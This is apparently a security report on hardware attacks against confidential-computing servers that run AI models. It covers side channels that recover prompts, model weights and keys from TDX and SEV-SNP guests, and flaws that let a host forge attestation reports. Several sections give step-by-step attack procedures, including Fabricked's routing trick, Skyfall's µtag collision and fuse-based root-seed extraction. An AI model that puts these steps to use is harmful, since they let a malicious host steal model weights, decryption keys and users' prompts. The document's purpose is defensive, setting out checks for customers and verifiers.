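TDXRay and SparSEEty both avoid single-stepping. Intel changed its defence against single-stepping after Wilke and colleagues got around it, and version 1.5.06 of the TDX module stopped all the methods then known. Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues soon found another method, which they describe in *TDXploit* (2025).

Intel's defence relies on running a random number of extra instructions, but all guests on a processor core share the random number generator's state. An attacker can start their own guest on the same core, work out the state and predict how many instructions the victim will run. This made single-stepping more than 99.99% accurate, better than the attackers managed with no defence.

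It takes one step every 3.7 milliseconds, so following a thousand instructions takes about 4 seconds and following a million takes just over an hour. That is too slow for tracking a model, but it suits short operations on valuable secrets. The team used it against a signature algorithm in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library. By combining it with a cache attack, they also extracted from a single run the secret used to generate one-time login codes. In an AI service, the obvious targets would be the keys that protect connections and decrypt the weights.

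Hornetz and colleagues left single-stepping out of their work because a timeout could expose such a slow attack and because Intel had announced a fix. Customers should not count on TDX's defence against single-stepping even after a fix, because Intel's response to the earlier *TDXDown* attack (2024) classed that protection as "defense-in-depth", an extra layer on top of what TDX promises.

### Whether AI software follows the makers' advice

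Intel and AMD both responded to TDXRay by leaving the problem to software developers. Intel pointed out that the attack relies on secret-dependent memory accesses, which software inside the guest can avoid. AMD regards the techniques as known and out of scope. It advised developers to use algorithms whose timing does not depend on secrets and to avoid secret-dependent memory accesses "where appropriate".

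AMD's customers may also be at risk. TDXRay's cache methods rely on features of Intel processors, but SparSEEty mainly needs page faults, which a host can also cause on SEV-SNP. Jo and colleagues tested SparSEEty only on TDX, so its accuracy on AMD is unknown, but there is no obvious reason it would fail.

The makers' advice works reasonably well for cryptography, where developers have followed it for years. According to *T-time attack analysis*, another post on the Flashbots forum, Intel told the discoverers of a different TDX attack that no further action was required, and the maintainers of the affected libraries fixed their code. For AI software, the record is poor:

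| Software | What depends on the prompt | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp | Lookups in the tokenizer's table | Hornetz and colleagues recovered prompts |
| Hugging Face Tokenizers, used with vLLM | Lookups in the tokenizer's tables, and a cache of earlier results | Lee and colleagues analysed the code |
| PowerInfer | Which neurons' weights it reads | Jo and colleagues recovered prompts and responses |

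The second row matters most for large services, because vLLM is a common way to run models on GPUs, but the evidence for it is weaker. Hugging Face's tokenizer arranges its table differently each time it starts. Lee and colleagues argue that an attacker can find the entries anyway, and they cite TDXRay as proof. But TDXRay attacked llama.cpp, where the layout is always the same for a given vocabulary, so finding one token on a page revealed all the others. With a random layout, the attacker would probably have to locate far more tokens one by one. That would lengthen the preparation, but a patient operator could still succeed because the layout stays fixed until the program restarts.

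Moving the tokenizer to the GPU would stop the host from watching its accesses, but it is too slow to be practical. When Lee and colleagues tried it, tokenizing became 632 times slower, because GPUs are bad at work that branches differently for every word. Researchers have since built CPU tokenizers that hide their accesses with tolerable overhead, but a provider has to choose to install one.

Intel and AMD are right that software can prevent these leaks, but until AI developers write it that way, their users have no protection from a host that watches memory accesses. An attestation report doesn't show that this protection is missing, so customers have to ask whether they have it.

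### Questions to put to a provider

1. **Where does tokenization run, and with which software?** If it runs in the guest on an ordinary tokenizer, the customer should assume that a malicious host can recover prompts. A good answer names a tokenizer built to hide its accesses. If the user's own device does the tokenizing, the server's tokenizer has nothing to leak.
2. **Where do the model's answers become text again?** A provider may have protected the prompt and forgotten the answer, which often repeats much of it.
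3. **Does any part of the model run on the ordinary processor?** "We use GPUs" is not enough, since SparSEEty worked on three of five models with half of the neurons on a GPU. The provider should confirm that the whole model stays there even when the GPU's memory is full.
4. **Which optimizations depend on the input?** The provider should list any skipping of neurons, mixture-of-experts routing, speculative decoding and reuse of earlier prompts, and explain how it tested each one for leaks.
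5. **Who can send prompts to the same guest, and how often does its software restart?** Mapping a tokenizer's table took the TDXRay team six hours and required prompts of their own. A guest that serves one customer, or restarts often with a new layout, is harder to map.
6. **Would the guest notice that someone was tracing it?** TDXRay causes unusually many page faults and cache misses, and Hornetz and colleagues suggest that a monitor inside the guest could look for them. They did not test such a monitor, so the provider should show that its own one works.
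7. **What has the provider changed since TDXRay?** The researchers notified Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI in November 2025, so these companies should be able to answer.

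## Checking whether weights and keys leak through encrypted memory and caches

TDXRay and SparSEEty recover text from the addresses a guest uses. A host may also learn something from the data itself. HyperTheft and CipherSteal used the ciphertext a guest leaves in the memory chips, and Skyfall, from November 2026, used the readable data a guest leaves in the caches.

### Why repeated values show in the ciphertext

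AMD's memory controller encrypts memory in separate blocks of 16 bytes. Yuan, Liu and colleagues, in *HyperTheft* (2024), give the calculation as

c = P(v ⊕ m) ⊕ m, with m = T(a)

Here v is the data, a is its physical address and c is the ciphertext. T turns the address into a mask m, ⊕ flips the bits of one value wherever the other has a 1, and P is the AES cipher with the guest's key. Nothing in the formula changes over time, so the encryption is deterministic, meaning that the same value at the same address always gives the same ciphertext.

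The controller could avoid repeating ciphertext by mixing in a counter that goes up with every write. But it would have to store all the counters and fetch the right one for each access. An 8-byte counter for every 16-byte block, for example, would increase memory use by 50%. Chip makers therefore use deterministic encryption for large memories, and Yuan and colleagues list Intel's TDX as one example.

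Repeats can be enough to reveal a key. Yuan, Liu and colleagues, in *CIPHERSTEAL* (2025), illustrate this with a program that sets a total to 0 and then adds the bits of a secret key to it one by one. Suppose the first three bits are 0, 1 and 0. The program writes to the same address four times (the ciphertexts here are invented and shortened):

| Write | Value | Ciphertext | What an observer can conclude |
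|---|---|---|---|
| Starting total | 0 | A7F2 | This is how 0 looks at this address |
| After adding the first bit | 0 | A7F2 | No change, so the bit is 0 |
| After adding the second bit | 1 | 3C91 | A change, so the bit is 1 |
| After adding the third bit | 1 | 3C91 | No change, so the bit is 0 |

The observer has read three bits of the key without decrypting anything. This requires knowing the program, but cryptographic libraries are usually public. The observer must also look at the memory between writes, which a host can do by pausing the guest with page faults or single-stepping. Real cryptographic code is more complicated than this example, but researchers have used the same principle against RSA software in SEV-SNP guests.

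### Ciphertext hiding

AMD's remedy is ciphertext hiding, an optional feature that stops the hypervisor from reading a guest's encrypted memory, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). The encryption is still deterministic, but the hypervisor no longer has ciphertext to compare.

This protects only against software attacks. Someone who attaches equipment to the memory can still record the ciphertext, and *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) cites an attack that could extract private keys from guests this way.

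AMD points customers to ciphertext hiding on Zen 5, so older servers may not have it, and customers renting newer ones still need to check whether the provider has switched it on. If it is off, a malicious host can read ciphertext at any time, so cryptographic code in the guest has to avoid writing repeated values that the host could recognize, for example by combining each sensitive value with a fresh random number before storing it.

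### HyperTheft and substitute weights

The results that a neural network writes to memory depend on its weights, even though a standard network makes the same memory accesses for every input. Before HyperTheft, security researchers generally thought that these fixed accesses prevented side channels from revealing the weights of a network in an enclave.

Many networks pass each neuron's result through the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with 0. Suppose a neuron produces −3 and then −8. ReLU turns both into 0, and if the program stores both zeros at the same address, the ciphertext repeats. With slightly different weights, the first result might have been 2, and the ciphertext would have changed between the two writes. A network runs these calculations in long loops that reuse the same addresses, so a full run leaves a long record of repeats and changes.

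This record contains too little information to work out each weight. A network can have millions of them, and getting even a few wrong can reduce its answers to random guesses. Yuan and colleagues therefore tried to produce different weights that do the same job. They built a hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs another network's weights. It takes the record of repeats from the victim's run and generates weights for a substitute model.

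The attacker needs to know only the type of input the victim network accepts, such as chest X-rays, and the type of task it performs. They don't need to know its structure or send it inputs of their own. One observed run is enough for a network that answers a yes-or-no question or predicts a number. A network that sorts images into ten categories takes at least ten runs, because the attack splits the task into ten yes-or-no questions and builds a substitute for each.

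The researchers generated more than 8,000 sets of weights, which reached a test accuracy of 77% to 97%. An accuracy of 77% is less impressive if the test consists of yes-or-no questions, since guessing gets half of them right when both answers are equally common. An accuracy of 97% would be good enough for many uses. The attacked networks included ResNet, a common type of image network, and transformers, and the data included the photo collection ImageNet and chest X-rays. The networks ran in several versions of PyTorch, a widely used AI framework, and as standalone programs produced by the Glow compiler.

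Attackers can also use substitute models for further attacks. Yuan and colleagues used theirs to infer whether particular examples had been in the victim model's training data, and to find which bits of the original weights an attacker should flip to ruin its predictions. Enclaves normally make both attacks harder because they return only the final answer and hide the network's intermediate calculations.

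### CipherSteal and the data users send

CipherSteal used the same kind of record to recover a network's input. Each write in the key example revealed exactly one bit, but here each repeat or change reveals very little about an image, because the network writes numbers that summarise a whole region of pixels.

Yuan and colleagues first turned the record into a rough, incomplete picture, then filled in what was missing. This works because the pixels in an image depend on each other. Most random combinations of pixels look like noise, so an attacker who knows what real images look like can rule out nearly all combinations.

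The attacker sends some images of their own to the network and records the ciphertext, but doesn't need to know the network's weights or structure. The researchers tested 13 networks, including a Vision Transformer, on five collections of images and videos. They varied the software and how much the attacker knew, which gave more than 100 settings. The success rate was above 90% in half of them.

They describe the recovered images as visually identical to the originals, though they did not try to recover every pixel. Images this close are enough to violate a patient's privacy, but relying on a small detail in a recovered scan would be risky because the second step might have added it.

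CipherSteal also works while a network is being trained inside an enclave. The researchers trained their own network on the recovered training images, and it gave the same answers as the victim network in more than 98% of cases. They could then use this copy to design images that fooled the victim, raising the success rate of such images from 0 to 30% in one setting.

### Whether these results still apply

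Ciphertext hiding would prevent the observations that both attacks need, at least by a host that has only software access. On a server without it, customers should assume the attacks still work. CipherSteal's threat model assumes that the processor has up-to-date microcode and that AMD has fixed all other known attacks.

Park, Kong and colleagues are more optimistic about patches in *DNN Latency Sequencing* (2026), where they write that a microcode patch can mitigate the ciphertext leak that HyperTheft relies on. They probably mean the patch that masks a guest's saved registers differently at every exit. That stops a host from comparing registers, but HyperTheft monitors the neural network's ordinary data in memory, which the patch does not mask, so it is safer to require ciphertext hiding.

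Park and colleagues point out that HyperTheft is limited to AMD in practice, because software on an Intel server cannot read an SGX enclave's ciphertext even with full administrator rights. The same is true of TDX, so an attacker on either would need physical access.

Their own attack took a different route to part of the same secret. They single-stepped neural networks inside SGX enclaves and measured how long each instruction took. Different types of layer call different functions, which leave different patterns in the timings. From these patterns they recovered the networks' architecture, meaning the number and type of layers and their settings:

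| Software running the network | Accuracy of the recovered architecture |
|---|---|
| Darknet | 97.3% |
| TensorFlow Lite | 96.4% |
| ONNX Runtime | 93.6% |

The attacker has to know which version of the software is running and be able to start the network repeatedly. HyperTheft is more accurate when the attacker knows the architecture, which the timing attack could reveal, though someone would first have to adapt that attack to AMD. Ciphertext hiding would not prevent the timing attack. If a company has adapted a public model, the architecture is already public.

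#### Large language models

HyperTheft's accuracy figures can't be reliably extended to large language models. Choosing the next token is a classification task with one category for each token in the vocabulary. For Llama 3.2, the method as Yuan and colleagues designed it would need 128,256 substitute models and at least as many observed runs. The attacker would then have yes-or-no classifiers that each work most of the time, and would still need further research to combine them into a model that writes sensible text.

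Matrix calculations for large models also normally run on a GPU. The intermediate results stay in the GPU's memory, so the host never sees them as ciphertext in the server's main memory. A provider that runs part of a model on the CPU loses this advantage.

The tests most resemble smaller services. A hospital that runs an X-ray classifier on the CPU of an SEV-SNP server without ciphertext hiding, for example, should take both attacks seriously, because researchers have attacked very similar systems.

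### How Skyfall gets data out of the cache

In Skyfall, a team from ETH Zurich and Google found a way for the hypervisor to read data that a guest has left in the processor's cache. Data there is not encrypted, so the attack doesn't involve ciphertext.

A cache is divided into sets, and each set has several slots, called ways. An address determines which set its data belongs in, but the data can be in any of that set's ways. Checking them all takes time and energy, so AMD's processors predict which way holds the data. They calculate a short hash of the address, called a µtag (micro-tag), and look in the way with a matching µtag. They also check the full physical address, in case the prediction was wrong.

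The µtag is a short hash, so some addresses must share the same one. If it were the remainder after dividing an address by 16, for example, addresses 35 and 83 would both have the µtag 3, and a program reading address 83 could briefly get the data at 35 instead. The real formula is more complicated, but it also produces collisions.

The processor detects the mistake and discards the wrong data, but by then it may have started other instructions that use the data, and how long they take can depend on its value. Transient Scheduler Attacks (TSA), a group of flaws in AMD processors made public in July 2025, are based on such leaks. "Transient" refers to work that the processor does and then discards.

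Programs normally use virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical ones. Earlier TSA attacks relied on collisions between µtags that the processor calculates from virtual addresses. *SKYFALL* shows that the processor also calculates µtags from physical addresses and from addresses that it uses only internally. An attacker can choose a virtual address whose µtag collides with one of these µtags, and so reach data that ordinary programs cannot request.

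To read a guest's registers, the attack proceeds as follows:

1. The hypervisor deliberately makes the guest fail to start. By the time the processor detects the problem, it has already loaded part of the guest's saved state, including register values, into the cache.
2. The processor returns control to the hypervisor without its usual cleanup, so the data stays there.
3. The hypervisor reads from an address of its own with a colliding µtag, and the processor briefly supplies the guest's data.
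4. The hypervisor infers the data from the timing of the instructions that follow.

A hypervisor has to resume a guest after every exit, so it can do this while the guest is mid-task as well as when a customer first launches it.

Skyfall also exploits gaps in AMD's earlier fixes for TSA, so a provider that patched its servers in 2025 still needs the newer microcode fix AMD has released. AMD assigned the flaw CVE-2026-40671.

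#### The disk key and the limits of the attack

The team recovered saved register values and a disk-encryption key from a test guest. To get the key, they changed the guest's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers. A real attacker could not do this, since changing the kernel would change the fingerprint in the attestation report.

According to The Hacker News, the team responded to this objection by saying that a hypervisor could use SEV-Step, a tool for single-stepping SEV guests, to advance the guest until the key reaches the registers. The test therefore shows that Skyfall can read a key once the guest is at the right point. Finding that point would take extra work but is probably achievable, since the StackWarp attacks depended on the same kind of precision.

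Skyfall can read a guest's memory as well as its registers, but only within narrow limits, so it is a poor way to copy a model's weights directly. Prompts are also safer from it, except for any fragments in the registers when the hypervisor interrupts the guest.

The researchers also used this technique to recover decrypted AMD microcode patches and protected data from System Management Mode, a highly privileged mode that a server's firmware uses. Neither belongs to the customer, but readable microcode could help other people find flaws in the processor.

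Ciphertext hiding is unlikely to help against Skyfall, because the hypervisor reads the data unencrypted from inside the chip. Asad and colleagues note that AMD has added options for partitioning caches and separating branch predictor state, but they still consider the side-channel risk higher than zero, and Skyfall supports their caution. A customer of a confidential virtual machine no longer has to trust the host's software, but does have to trust AMD to clear a guest's leftover data from the chip however the guest stops.

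### What the stolen data is worth

| Attack | What the attacker gets | What it was tested on | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperTheft | New weights that do roughly the same job | Networks for classification and for predicting numbers | Ciphertext hiding |
| CipherSteal | Close copies of images and videos | 13 image and video networks | Ciphertext hiding |
| Skyfall | Register values, including a disk key | A test guest with a modified kernel | AMD's 2026 microcode |

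Skyfall yields the least data, but it is the greatest threat to a developer of a large model because it could expose the key to the stored weights. A 32-byte key fits into four of the processor's ordinary registers, and an attacker can use it to decrypt an exact copy of the model. HyperTheft produces a substitute that makes mistakes the original would not, and the attacker can't be sure where.

The team extracted a disk key, not a key for model weights, but the processor handles both the same way. If a service keeps its weights on an encrypted disk, the disk key and the weight key may be the same. The guest can erase a weight key from memory once it has loaded the model, which leaves an attacker only a short time to capture it. However, the host can stop the guest at any time, and a replacement guest will have to fetch the key and load the weights again.

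Patching the server prevents further theft, but a key that has already been stolen still works. Encrypting the weights again with a new key protects only the new file. Anyone with the stolen key and a copy of the old file can still decrypt it, so a developer who suspects that someone has extracted a key has to assume that the attacker has the model.

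## Checking whether an attestation report can be believed

A key server sends the key to a model's weights to any guest with an acceptable attestation report, so an attacker whose false report passes the check receives the key without needing Skyfall or anything like it. Similarly, a user's phone that accepts a false report will encrypt prompts for the attacker's software. On SEV-SNP, both can happen even when the report's signature is valid and every field has the expected value.

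### What an SEV-SNP report contains

The guest requests the report through the host, which passes the encrypted request to the secure processor and carries the answer back. The verifier, meaning the software that checks the report for the customer, should look at six parts:

| Part | Contents | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Launch measurement | A 48-byte hash of the guest's initial memory | It matches the software the customer expects |
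| Guest policy | Options fixed at launch, such as whether the host may debug the guest and whether the guest accepts SMT | Debugging is off, and the other options are as agreed |
| TCB version | Patch levels of the secure processor's bootloader, the SEV-SNP firmware and the microcode | None is below the customer's minimum |
| User-supplied data | Up to 64 bytes from the guest, typically a hash of its public key and the verifier's random number | Both belong to the current connection |
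| Chip ID | A number that identifies the processor | AMD's certificate is for the same chip |
| Signature | Made with the chip's own key | It is valid under that certificate |

The guest policy is easy to overlook. If it permits debugging, the host can have the secure processor decrypt or overwrite any page of the guest's memory. Developers need this for testing, but a guest that allows it has no protection from its host, even if its launch measurement is correct.

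The secure processor keeps each guest's measurement and policy in a page of main memory called the guest context page. It encrypts this page with a key that changes at every boot, and the reverse map table (RMP) is supposed to stop the host from writing to it. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde point out in *FABRICKED* that SEV-SNP has no other check that would reveal a change to the page. If the RMP fails, the host can alter what the secure processor will later sign.

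### How the signature proves the patch level

The chip signs the report with its versioned chip endorsement key (VCEK). The verifier downloads a certificate for this key from AMD, using the chip ID and TCB version in the report, and follows a chain of certificates up to the AMD Root Key. Cloud providers can instead install their own signing key, the VLEK. They deliver it to the chip over a channel that the VCEK secures, so it is only as trustworthy as the VCEK.

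On the older SEV and SEV-ES, each chip had one fixed signing key, and the firmware version was a field in the report. An attacker could install old firmware with a known vulnerability, steal the key and sign reports containing any version number. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) explains how AMD tried to prevent this on SEV-SNP by making the key depend on the firmware version.

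Each chip contains a secret root seed of 256 bits. When the machine starts, permanent code in the secure processor, the BootROM, puts the seed through a one-way hash function many times and gives the firmware only the result. In simplified form, firmware with version number v receives

s(v) = H applied (255 − v) times to the root seed

where H is the hash function and v runs from 0 to 255. Version 5 gets the value after 250 rounds and version 4 the value after 251. Anyone with the value for version 5 can work out the one for version 4 by hashing it once more. Going the other way would mean reversing the hash, which is infeasible. The chip repeats the procedure for the bootloader, the SEV-SNP firmware and the microcode, so the final key depends on all three version numbers.

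A host that reinstalls old firmware and breaks into it can therefore steal only an old key. A verifier that requires a newer version will reject signatures made with that key. Tying the key to the firmware version is better proof of the patch level than a version number in the report, but only as long as the root seed stays secret.

### A guest that changes after launch

If a host uses StackWarp to gain root access after launch, a new report will still have the original measurement and a valid signature, and everything in it will be true.

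The verifier can find out whether the machine was vulnerable to the attack, but not whether the attack happened. AMD released microcode against StackWarp in July and October 2025, according to The Hacker News, and Shen and Qin note that such updates come with higher version numbers. If the report shows an older microcode version, the attack may still work. StackWarp needs SMT, so a customer can also launch the guest with a policy that forbids SMT and confirm that policy in the report.

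The launch measurement also leaves out some of the data that the host supplies while the guest starts. Shen and Qin cite BadAML, an attack by Takekoshi and others that uses ACPI tables, which a machine's firmware uses to describe the hardware to the operating system. These tables can contain small programs that the guest's kernel runs. Because the measurement does not cover the tables, a malicious host can use them to run its own code in the kernel of a guest whose report shows nothing wrong. The report has no field that a verifier could check for this, so the customer has to examine how the guest's software handles tables from the host.

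### A platform that the host set up wrongly

An AMD server processor consists of several pieces of silicon. An interconnect called Infinity Fabric carries data between the cores, main memory, devices and the secure processor. Software sets its routing rules when the machine starts. This is harmless on an ordinary server, because customers trust that software. SEV-SNP treats the boot firmware and the hypervisor as possible attackers, but both can change parts of the routing.

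A team at ETH Zurich has used this to break SEV-SNP in several ways. It calls these interconnect corruption attacks and documents them on its website, XCA. The attacks exploit the connections between the parts of the chip and the rules about who may configure them. They are not microarchitectural attacks in the narrow sense, unlike StackWarp, which exploits the way a core executes instructions. They matter to anyone who relies on attestation because they can put false statements into a correctly signed report.

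SEV-SNP is vulnerable as it starts, when the secure processor fills in the RMP. The table is in main memory, and some of its entries protect the table itself, so the RMP cannot keep the host out until those entries are in place. RMPocalypse, an earlier attack by members of the same group, exploited this in 2025. According to Shen and Qin, the host's cores and the secure processor were not properly synchronised during setup, so the hypervisor could control the table's initial contents.

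#### Fabricked

Fabricked gets a similar result by misrouting the secure processor's writes:

1. The attacker installs modified boot firmware that leaves the routing settings unlocked.
2. Just before the secure processor sets up the RMP, the host adds a routing rule for the table's addresses. The rule sends the secure processor's requests to a place where no device answers, so its writes disappear. It does not affect requests from the host's own cores, which still reach the memory.
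3. The setup ends without an error. The table in memory still has the contents that the host put there, including permission for the host to change it.
4. The host removes the rule, and the machine runs normally.

Two mistakes by AMD made this possible. The secure processor's firmware did not check that the boot firmware had locked the routing. The interconnect also applied the rules for devices before the rules for memory, even for the secure processor's memory requests.

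With the RMP under its control, the host can write to the guest context page. It can't read the page, but it can change the encrypted block that contains the debugging option. Any change randomizes the block's 16 bytes of data, so the bit that permits debugging has a 50% chance of becoming 1. The host repeats this until the bit is 1, which should take two attempts on average. Schlüter and colleagues measured an average of 1.97 attempts over 1,006 runs, and the average attack took less than 2 milliseconds. The host could then read and write the memory of a guest that had already passed attestation.

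The host can also forge the measurement, and this attack worked every time it was tried. The host starts a guest with the honest software and copies the encrypted measurement from its context page. Then it starts a malicious guest and pastes the copy over that guest's own measurement before the guest requests a report. The copy decrypts correctly because AMD's memory encryption is deterministic, which HyperTheft also exploited.

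A forged measurement defeats the other checks too. The malicious guest puts its own public key and the verifier's random number into the user-supplied data, as an honest guest would. WhatsApp users' phones also look up the measurement in Cloudflare's log, but a measurement copied from software in the log would pass.

#### BreakFAST and Staleus

The attack in *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) does not need modified boot firmware. Some components inside the chip accept certain settings only from the secure processor, but the host can move the addresses at which these components receive their settings so that they overlap ordinary memory. The host then creates a dummy guest that permits debugging and makes a legitimate request for the secure processor to write data into that guest's memory. The interconnect delivers the data to the component instead, with the secure processor's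 full privileges. This is called a confused deputy attack, because the attacker gets a more privileged party to act on its behalf.

The team used this method to switch off the RMP checks on devices. A graphics card controlled by the host could then write to the victim's guest context page, and the rest of the attack worked much like Fabricked. The team turned on debugging 100,000 times without a failure, taking 3.2 milliseconds each time on average. Forging the measurement also worked every time.

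XCA's *Staleus* (2026) describes an attack that forges the guest context page without redirecting anything. Cores often hold newer versions of data in their caches than main memory does, and the chip normally ensures that every component gets the newest version. The host can change a setting so that the secure processor skips the caches. The secure processor then works with outdated data, and a core that later empties its cache can overwrite what the secure processor has just written. The attacker uses these inconsistencies to forge the page and needs only control of the hypervisor.

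#### Mior

Mior became widely known in November 2026. Like Fabricked, it interferes with the setup of the RMP, but it redirects the secure processor's writes to a graphics card's memory. The researchers chose a graphics card because they believe the secure processor reads the values back to check them, and a card can return what was written to it. According to XCA's *Mior* (2026), the secure processor's checks pass while critical protections stay uninitialized.

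The researchers then turned on debugging for a guest configured to prohibit it, and read and changed the guest's memory. The Hacker News reports that this succeeded in all 1,000 attempts. The failure rate is therefore probably below about 0.3%, so an attacker with the right access can rely on the attack. In a second test, the team copied the measurement of a harmless guest into a malicious one, whose reports then described the harmless software. Both tests worked with ciphertext hiding switched on, so the main protection against HyperTheft and CipherSteal does not stop these attacks.

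Mior is a separate flaw from Fabricked, and AMD's fix for Fabricked does not stop it. To exploit Mior, an attacker must control the hypervisor and the boot firmware and have a plug-in device such as a graphics card. AI servers normally have several such devices.

| Attack | What the host does | What the attacker needs | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | Makes the secure processor's writes to the RMP disappear | Hypervisor and boot firmware | EPYC 9135 |
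| BreakFAST | Diverts the secure processor's writes to components inside the chip | Hypervisor and a device that can write to memory | EPYC 9124 and 9135 |
| Staleus | Makes the secure processor work with outdated data | Hypervisor | EPYC 9124 and 9135 |
| Mior | Sends the secure processor's writes to a graphics card | Hypervisor, boot firmware and a plug-in device | EPYC 9135 |

The EPYC 9124 is a Zen 4 processor and the 9135 is a Zen 5. Older chips aren't shown to be safe by being missing from the list, because the team had no Zen 3 or Zen 4 machine on which it could replace the boot firmware. It considers both generations potentially vulnerable to Mior.

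#### Who can change the boot firmware

SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand malicious boot firmware, but it still matters to customers that Fabricked and Mior require such firmware. A cloud provider that designs its own motherboards can install any boot firmware it likes. An intruder who has taken over the hypervisor may not be able to, because some motherboards have a separate chip that lets only firmware signed by the manufacturer start. SEV-SNP doesn't communicate with that chip, so a report doesn't show whether the server has one. Either attacker could use BreakFAST or Staleus.

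Like the cloud provider, a developer under inspection by a regulator owns the server and chooses the firmware, so it could present the measurement of an approved model's software while running something else.

#### What a verifier can detect

A verifier can't recognise a copied measurement, because the secure processor signs it like any other. Asking for a second report also won't reliably reveal that the host has changed a guest's debugging option, because the request has to go through the host, which can restore the original page first. In the BreakFAST tests, the host paused the guest during the attack and restored everything before letting it continue.

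The patch level is more useful because the signing key depends on the firmware that the chip actually loaded, even in the published attacks, where the host falsifies the measurement or the policy. A machine that lacks a fix should therefore still report the old version number, and a verifier can reject it by requiring the newer one. This works only if AMD raised the number with the fix, as Shen and Qin say it did for RMPocalypse and Fabricked.

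This does not help before a fix exists. The ETH team reported Fabricked to AMD in August 2025 and BreakFAST and Staleus the following month, and verifiers could not have screened for any of them then. For Mior, AMD dated its new SEV firmware 12 August 2026 but planned to give server makers the accompanying platform firmware only in December. Schlüter and colleagues also describe a problem with such disclosures: AMD has to tell cloud providers about a flaw before it tells their customers, so that the providers can patch it, but the providers are also the possible attackers.

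It is less clear whether Intel's TDX has similar problems. Staleus does not apply to it, because TDX doesn't depend on a separate secure processor. The ETH team could not examine how Intel checks the routing, because Intel keeps the mechanism secret. A Google review that considered malicious boot firmware on TDX found no weakness, but the reviewers complained that they lacked specifications and source code. The same result would be more reassuring for AMD, because its partly open firmware let outsiders examine it properly.

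### A stolen signing key

In May 2026 Shen and Qin published a software-only method for extracting the root seed from AMD's third-generation EPYC processors (Milan). Earlier extractions required tampering with the chip's power supply. The new method requires control of the host and the ability to rewrite the boot firmware, which the server's remote-management controller can provide.

An attacker first runs their own code on the secure processor. On Milan, AMD's signature covered the encrypted firmware, so if an attacker changes the decryption key, the signature remains valid but the firmware decrypts to different instructions. Shen and Qin found that a search of a few minutes was enough to make the first instruction jump to code of their choice.

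AMD had mentioned this flaw in a 2021 bulletin, without details. In response, it stopped shipping encrypted firmware and raised the version number. It could not stop a host from reinstalling the old firmware, because nobody can change the BootROM in a finished chip, and Milan has no mechanism that rejects an old bootloader. But up to this point the versioned key still worked as AMD had designed it. The old firmware only ever receives the old seed, so an attacker who controlled it could not sign as an updated machine.

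The second step gets around that limit. The chip stores the root seed in fuses, tiny switches that can go from 0 to 1 but never back. The BootROM blocks anyone from reading them after it has used them, but Shen and Qin discovered that the secure processor's firmware could still write to them. They describe two ways to exploit this:

- **Replacing AMD's key.** The attacker burns the hash of their own public key into another set of fuses, and the chip then accepts firmware that the attacker has signed. The attacker gives this firmware the version number 255. According to the formula, version 255 receives the seed after zero rounds of hashing, which is the root seed.
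- **Testing one bit at a time.** The attacker sets one fuse of the seed to 1, restarts the machine and looks at the signing key. If the key has changed, the bit used to be 0. If it hasn't, the bit was already 1. After 256 restarts the attacker knows the whole seed. At ten minutes per restart, that would take a little under two days.

The second method leaves the chip with a seed of all ones, so the chip's own reports no longer match AMD's certificate. By then the attacker doesn't need the chip, because anyone with the original seed can sign reports on an ordinary computer.

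#### Why updating does not help

The usual remedy for a leaked VCEK is to install newer firmware, which gives the chip a new key that the thief cannot calculate. But a thief with the root seed can calculate the key for every firmware version, including versions that AMD hasn't released. The thief can then forge a report showing the latest patches a verifier might demand, even if the machine runs the oldest firmware or does not exist.

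AMD told Shen and Qin in April 2026 that it saw no need for action, because the attacker must first run code on the secure processor through a flaw that AMD had already disclosed. This is a poor answer, because AMD's protection against that older flaw depended on keeping the root seed out of reach of old firmware, and Shen and Qin showed that old firmware can reach it. Most of the remedies they propose would require changing the hardware or the BootROM, which AMD can't do on chips it has already sold.

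On the newer Zen 4 and Zen 5 chips, the secure processor also checks a hash of the decrypted firmware, which blocks the first step. Shen and Qin demonstrated the fuse problem only on Milan. If later chips share it, their root seeds are safe only until someone finds another way to run code on the secure processor.

#### What a verifier can detect

A verifier can't tell a forged signature from a real one, since both come from the same key. But AMD's certificate for that key names the product line, so the verifier can recognise a Milan processor and refuse it, whatever patch level the report contains.

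Each chip has its own seed, so an attacker can impersonate only the chips they have broken into. This gives little protection by itself, because an attacker could buy a used Milan processor, extract its seed at home and use it to sign reports for a fake server anywhere. A verifier that accepts any genuine AMD chip would accept those reports. Checking the chip ID against a list of those in the provider's data centre would catch this attacker, but not a provider that had extracted the seeds of its own chips. A regulator can therefore learn almost nothing from a Milan report supplied by a company it is inspecting.

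### A genuine report from another machine

An attacker may also be able to use a real report from an honest machine. Suppose a phone connects to the attacker's unprotected server and requests a report. The server forwards the request to a genuine guest elsewhere and returns the guest's report. The signature, the measurement and the patch level are all correct, but the phone is still connected to the attacker's server.

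The hash of the guest's public key in the user-supplied data is meant to prevent this. If the phone encrypts its prompt with that key, the attacker's server can pass the prompt on but can't read it. Many services build the check into TLS, the protocol that protects ordinary web connections. In attested TLS, the server presents its report during connection setup, and the protocol ties the report to that connection.

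SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), which summarises an article in The Register, describes work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. The researchers examined seven methods of binding an attestation report to a connection. None prevented a relay attack in which the client verifies a legitimate server but encrypts its data for a malicious one. The affected systems include Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Contrast, a confidential computing product from Edgeless Systems. The flaw, CVE-2026-33697, is rated high severity.

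According to SC Media, the problem is that the protocol focuses on the integrity of the software and not on the location of the server. A report can show that a genuine processor started the expected software, but the client usually can't tell whether it has reached the intended machine. If an attacker compromises one machine, for example by stealing its keys through physical access, and can divert connections to it, clients of uncompromised servers will accept it as a substitute.

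Meta's design gives an insider an opportunity to divert phones to a compromised guest, because a load balancer chooses which guest each phone reaches. The relay run by another company makes it hard to pick out one user, but it would not prevent an insider from sending a share of all users to that guest. SC Media mentions no attack on real users. How serious the flaw is for a particular service depends on what else the attacker has to control. Meta and other providers should be able to explain which of their machines a diverted connection could reach.

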